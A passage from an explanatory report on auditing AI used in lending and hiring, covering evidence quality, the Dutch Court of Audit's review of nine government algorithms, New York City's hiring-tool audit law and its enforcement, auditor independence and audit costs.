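| 9. Set remedies | The action, the named person and the deadline | The bank promises more training |
| 10. Re-audit | Which changes call for a new audit | The bank cites an old result for a new version |

Interviews are most useful when they produce something the auditor can check. Asking officers to show the last recommendation they overrode and describe what happened next leads to a log entry and perhaps a manager's email, while asking whether they feel free to override the AI tends to get only a polite yes. The auditor should interview a random sample of current officers and a few who have recently left, since those who have left have less reason to be careful about what they say.

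The response step protects the bank from the auditor's mistakes, but it also gives the bank a chance to pressure the auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable AI, recommends structured opportunities to correct factual errors without undue influence on the conclusions. The bank might get two weeks to show that the auditor misread a log, but it shouldn't be able to raise its score with a policy it wrote after the audit began.

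Brundage and colleagues also want every finding to state the assumptions it depends on and to expire when one of them no longer holds. At the bank, a new model, a different cut-off, a redesigned screen or less time per file could each cause a finding to expire. The repeat audit can be smaller than the first. If only the screen has changed, the auditor has to repeat the tests with officers but can skip the documents on training data.

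### Ranking the evidence

Suppose the bank claims that its officers catch most of the AI's wrong recommendations. The table lists four ways it could support this claim, from weakest to strongest, using invented figures.

| Evidence | Example | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | A manager explains that officers check every file | What the manager believes, or would like the auditor to believe |
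| Document | The manual requires officers to check every debt figure | The bank has a rule |
| Log | Officers opened the bank statement before 62 of 100 accepted refusals | What officers did, as far as the software recorded it |
| Auditor's own test | Officers overrode 60 of 100 wrong recommendations | How often officers catch errors of the kinds in the test |

This order suits claims about behaviour. For a claim about what the software company has promised, the signed contract is the best evidence. A private interview may reveal more than any log about whether officers fear for their bonuses. Logs also cover ordinary days, which tests rarely do. It is worth collecting at least two kinds of evidence for each critical criterion and printing the kind of evidence next to the score, so that readers can tell a score of 2 based on a test from one based on a manual.

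The evidence an auditor can collect depends on their access to the system. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can run cases through the AI and see the outputs. White-box access adds the model's internal parameters and calculations, and "outside-the-box" access covers code, documents, data and the developer's own test results. None of these includes the people who use the AI, so the bank's auditor also needs time with loan officers at their usual screens. For an oversight test, this matters more than white-box access.

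An auditor who receives only documents can prove some failures but very few successes. If the criterion is that loan officers can override the AI alone, a manual that requires a manager's approval for every override is enough to fail the bank. But a manual that allows officers to override alone doesn't show whether they do. The mock audits by Mantri and Sasikumar reviewed designs, documentation and simulation results, and their paper mentions no observation of loan officers or physicians at work. Their warning that the lending AI improperly influenced human judgement is therefore best read as a prediction.

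### The Dutch audit of nine algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines how the Dutch government carries out its policies, has run one of the most careful audits against fixed criteria. It published the criteria in *Understanding algorithms* in January 2021, more than a year before it reported any verdicts. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) then applied them to nine algorithms in nine organisations, three of which met all the basic requirements.

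The Court's full Dutch report, *Algoritmes getoetst* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2022), explains that the Court chose algorithms that were in use, heavily affected people or businesses, and seemed likely to have problems. This was a sensible use of limited staff, but, as the report acknowledges, it means the six failures don't show what share of all government algorithms would fail.

Each organisation had to explain how it limited each risk and supply supporting documents. At least two assessors judged whether every safeguard was effective, partly effective or ineffective, then rated the remaining risk as low, medium or high. They sent their findings to the organisation, considered its reply and any further documents, and reassessed the safeguards. A high remaining risk on any important element meant a fail, so good privacy rules couldn't make up for poor control over who could change the software.

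The criteria caught serious faults:

- The office responsible for identity documents had outsourced the software that judges passport photographs, without clear agreements about the algorithm in the contract. It couldn't check whether the software still worked properly or rejected some groups' photographs more often.
- Six of the nine organisations didn't know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data.
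- The police didn't check their crime-forecasting system for bias, and had collected data on nationality that the system didn't use.
- Organisations that process cases in bulk often took the absence of error messages as proof that the algorithm was working.

Most of these findings are about missing safeguards. The assessors saw the models that most of the organisations used, but didn't measure the models' errors for different groups themselves. They concluded that they couldn't rule out bias, because the organisations had mostly not looked for it.

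Human oversight received even less attention. The framework links its questions to ethical principles, including respect for human autonomy. Only one of the 47 questions on governance, models and data, and privacy is linked to that principle, and it concerns whether automated decisions comply with the law.

The Court described officials' work in detail for only one algorithm, which handled businesses' applications for financial support during the COVID-19 pandemic. The software approved low-risk applications automatically and sent the rest to an official with notes on what to check, such as contradictory data. The assessors interviewed staff but didn't test whether officials noticed when a warning was wrong. They also found that the agency had not analysed the differences between what businesses applied for and what it awarded, so it was unclear whether it was approving and rejecting the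 right applications. A test using a few hundred old files with known answers could have addressed both points.

The response to the audit was weaker than its findings warranted. The responsible state secretary asked the ministries' own information and privacy officers whether the six algorithms could stay in use while the organisations fixed the faults, and accepted their assurance that the risks were under control for now. Some of the organisations disputed the conclusions. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) called the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying.

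An audit of nine systems also leaves most systems unexamined. DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports that the Court later counted 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tested. The government had not properly assessed the dangers of about half of them, and only 5% were in its public register.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 makes employers responsible for arranging audits of certain automated hiring and promotion tools. They cannot use such a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

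The main measure is the *impact ratio*:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{share of the group that the tool selects}}{\text{share of the most selected group that it selects}}$$

If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply.

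The ratio measures the tool's selections, not what recruiters do with them. Suppose two employers use this tool. Recruiters at the first accept all its selections, while recruiters at the second turn down ten of the 40 women it selected and none of the men. After the recruiters' decisions, the ratio for women is 0.8 at the first employer and 0.6 at the second, yet both could publish the same audit. The law doesn't require the audit to measure whether anyone overrides the tool when it is wrong.

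#### How employers decide whether the law applies

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. They couldn't conclude that the other employers had broken the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered. The title refers to this situation, in which outsiders can confirm that an employer complied but not that it failed to. An employer without a published audit may not use a covered tool, may be waiting for an auditor, or may be hiding its audit.

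A tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties. This is a serious flaw, because an employer can avoid the audit by asserting that its recruiters decide for themselves, which is the claim an audit should test. The invented South branch could make the same claim about its loan officers, who made the AI's results worse.

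Employers also have a financial reason not to publish an audit. According to *Null Compliance*, one continuous violation would cost at most $547,500 a year, while a published audit with bad figures could help someone bring a discrimination case that costs the employer more.

A better rule would cover any tool whose output a person sees before making an important decision about someone. An employer that thinks its tool should be exempt could file a short public statement of its reasons. Inspectors could then check that claim, whereas now they can see only that a web page is missing.

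#### What the published audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies. The city keeps no central collection, and some employers replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address.

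At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits, so the measure picked up differences worth investigating. But it was often unclear whose hiring the figures described. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit containing little or none of its own data. When there is too little historical data, auditors may use test data instead. In at least one case, the auditors generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the results did not measure how the tool scored applicants.

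Missing data were a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Let $a$ be the number of known applicants from a group, $s$ the number of them whom the tool selected, and $x$ the number of applicants whose group nobody recorded. If all $x$ belonged to this group, its true selection rate would lie in the range

$$\frac{s}{a+x} \le \text{selection rate} \le \frac{s+x}{a+x}$$

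Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, a ratio of 0.9, and has also scored 20 people of unknown sex. If all 20 were women, the true ratio could be from 0.75 to 1.08, depending on how many of them the tool selected. Gerchick and colleagues calculate that, on this extreme assumption, 70% of the reported ratios could really be below 0.8. The figure is 28% if the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones. Under both assumptions, many of these results count as undecided.

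#### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had reviewed 32 published audits and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

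The department relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Candidates are also unlikely to complain if they don't know that a tool scored them. 100 Percent Bronx (2025), a local blog, reports that the department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers hadn't disclosed their use of AI.

The test calls are a good example of the auditor's own tests. A few telephone calls revealed a fault that a reviewer would have missed by reading only the complaint procedure.

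### Audits that test human oversight

No published audit from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested staff by giving them wrong AI recommendations and counting how many they stopped. Public auditors are still mostly trying to find out which systems exist. BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight Across New York State* describes a review of four state agencies that found no inventory of AI, limited training and inadequate safeguards. According to City & State (2026), a later review of New York City's AI criticised the city for relying on its agencies to report which tools they use.

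The closest substitute is the European Commission's experiment on discrimination in hiring and lending. But the researchers built the AI for the experiment, so the results don't show how well any particular bank oversees its own system.

New York City's department has now agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. During a demonstration, an inspector could ask a recruiter to reject a recommendation on the live screen. This would show whether the recruiter can override the tool, but not how often recruiters notice its mistakes.

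### Who audits and who pays

| | Self-assessment | Paid third-party audit | Public inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the bank | Staff time | A fee and staff time | Staff time; the public pays the inspectors |
| Independence | None | Depends on who chooses and pays the auditor | Usually the greatest |
| Access | Complete, except to the provider's secrets | Whatever the contracts allow | Whatever the law allows |
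| Main weakness | The bank can ignore bad results | The auditor wants to be hired again | Too few inspectors, or too little expertise |

Self-assessment is the cheapest way to find faults early. *Can AI be Auditable?* notes that outsiders don't consider internal audits credible, partly because organisations rarely share the results. The bank should still do one before an external audit, so that it doesn't pay the external auditor to find basic faults such as an override button that doesn't work.

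A paid auditor has a reason to please the client. Gerchick and colleagues mention one auditor that declared whether tools had "passed" various standards, even where data on race or sex were missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool on anything. Employers may have withheld audits that reported failures, but the published audits would then be a misleading sample.

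Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that standard terms stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between the industry and its auditors. They also want payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. For example, banks could pay into a common fund, and the regulator could assign the auditors. (Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI, which would gain business from such a system, but the conflict of interest they describe is real.)

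Public inspectors don't have this conflict, but they can still do poor work, as New York's department did. The Comptroller exposed this by repeating the department's reviews. A regulator could likewise repeat a random 5% of paid audits and publish any differences, which would give auditors a reason to be careful.

### What the report should disclose about the audit

Readers can judge an auditor's independence only if the report contains the relevant facts. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes six headings, which the table fills in for an invented audit of the bank.

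| Heading | Example |
|---|---|
| Who the auditors are | Two former lenders and a statistician; their fourth audit of a lending system |
| What they evaluated | Personal loans at all branches; model 4.2, cut-off 60, March screen |
| How they did it | The published rubric, a 200-file seeded-error test and 12 interviews |
| Access and resources | A year of logs and the live screen for six weeks; nothing on the model's training data |
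| Integrity | The bank chose them from three bidders and paid in advance; they sell it nothing else |
| Review | A second firm checked the calculations; the bank's objections are in an appendix |

The report should also justify its methods and state its assumptions and limitations. In this example, the auditors can't give the bank any credit for how the software company selected the training data, because those data are missing.

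Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI models from 0 to 2 under each heading. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators examined, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for integrity. Seventeen of the 20 reports contained nothing on how the evaluators were chosen or paid. Many came from the developers, who may have thought the answer obvious. The scores measure disclosure, not quality, so a report can earn full marks for review if its writers disclose that it had no outside review.

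### Matching the effort to the risk

Some of the regulators and policymakers whom Mantri and Sasikumar surveyed in 2023 worried that the resources needed for oversight might be "too significant". The paper contains no cost estimate. A rough one for the invented bank, in hours of everyone's time, might look like this:

| Audit | What it includes | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Documents, contracts, a check of the logs and a demonstration on the live screen | 40 |
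| Standard | The basic audit, interviews and a seeded-error test with 200 files | 190 |
| Full | The standard audit, and a panel that re-decides 1,000 files | 520 |

Most of the additional time goes to experienced lenders. If two of them each spend ten minutes on every file, establishing the right answers takes about 67 hours of their combined time for 200 files and 333 hours for 1,000. Owotogbe and colleagues point out that expensive testing limits how much auditors can do, and so how strong their evidence is. A regulator that can't afford full audits everywhere should record that an audit was basic. The bank could then earn credit for its documents but not for its officers' ability to catch errors.

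Banks that use the same AI can share some of the work. One auditor could examine the software company's documents and test the model once for all of them. But each bank still needs a test of its own officers, screen and rules, as New York's pooled data show.

The level of audit should depend on how many people the system affects and how badly a wrong decision could hurt them. A system shouldn't get a lower level of audit on the claim that people make the final decision unless a test supports that claim. A bank that lends to 50,000 people a year might have a full audit every three years and a standard one in between, while a small lender might have a basic audit each year and a standard one after any major change. The regulator could also pick a few small lenders at random for a full audit, so that all of them know their officers might be tested.
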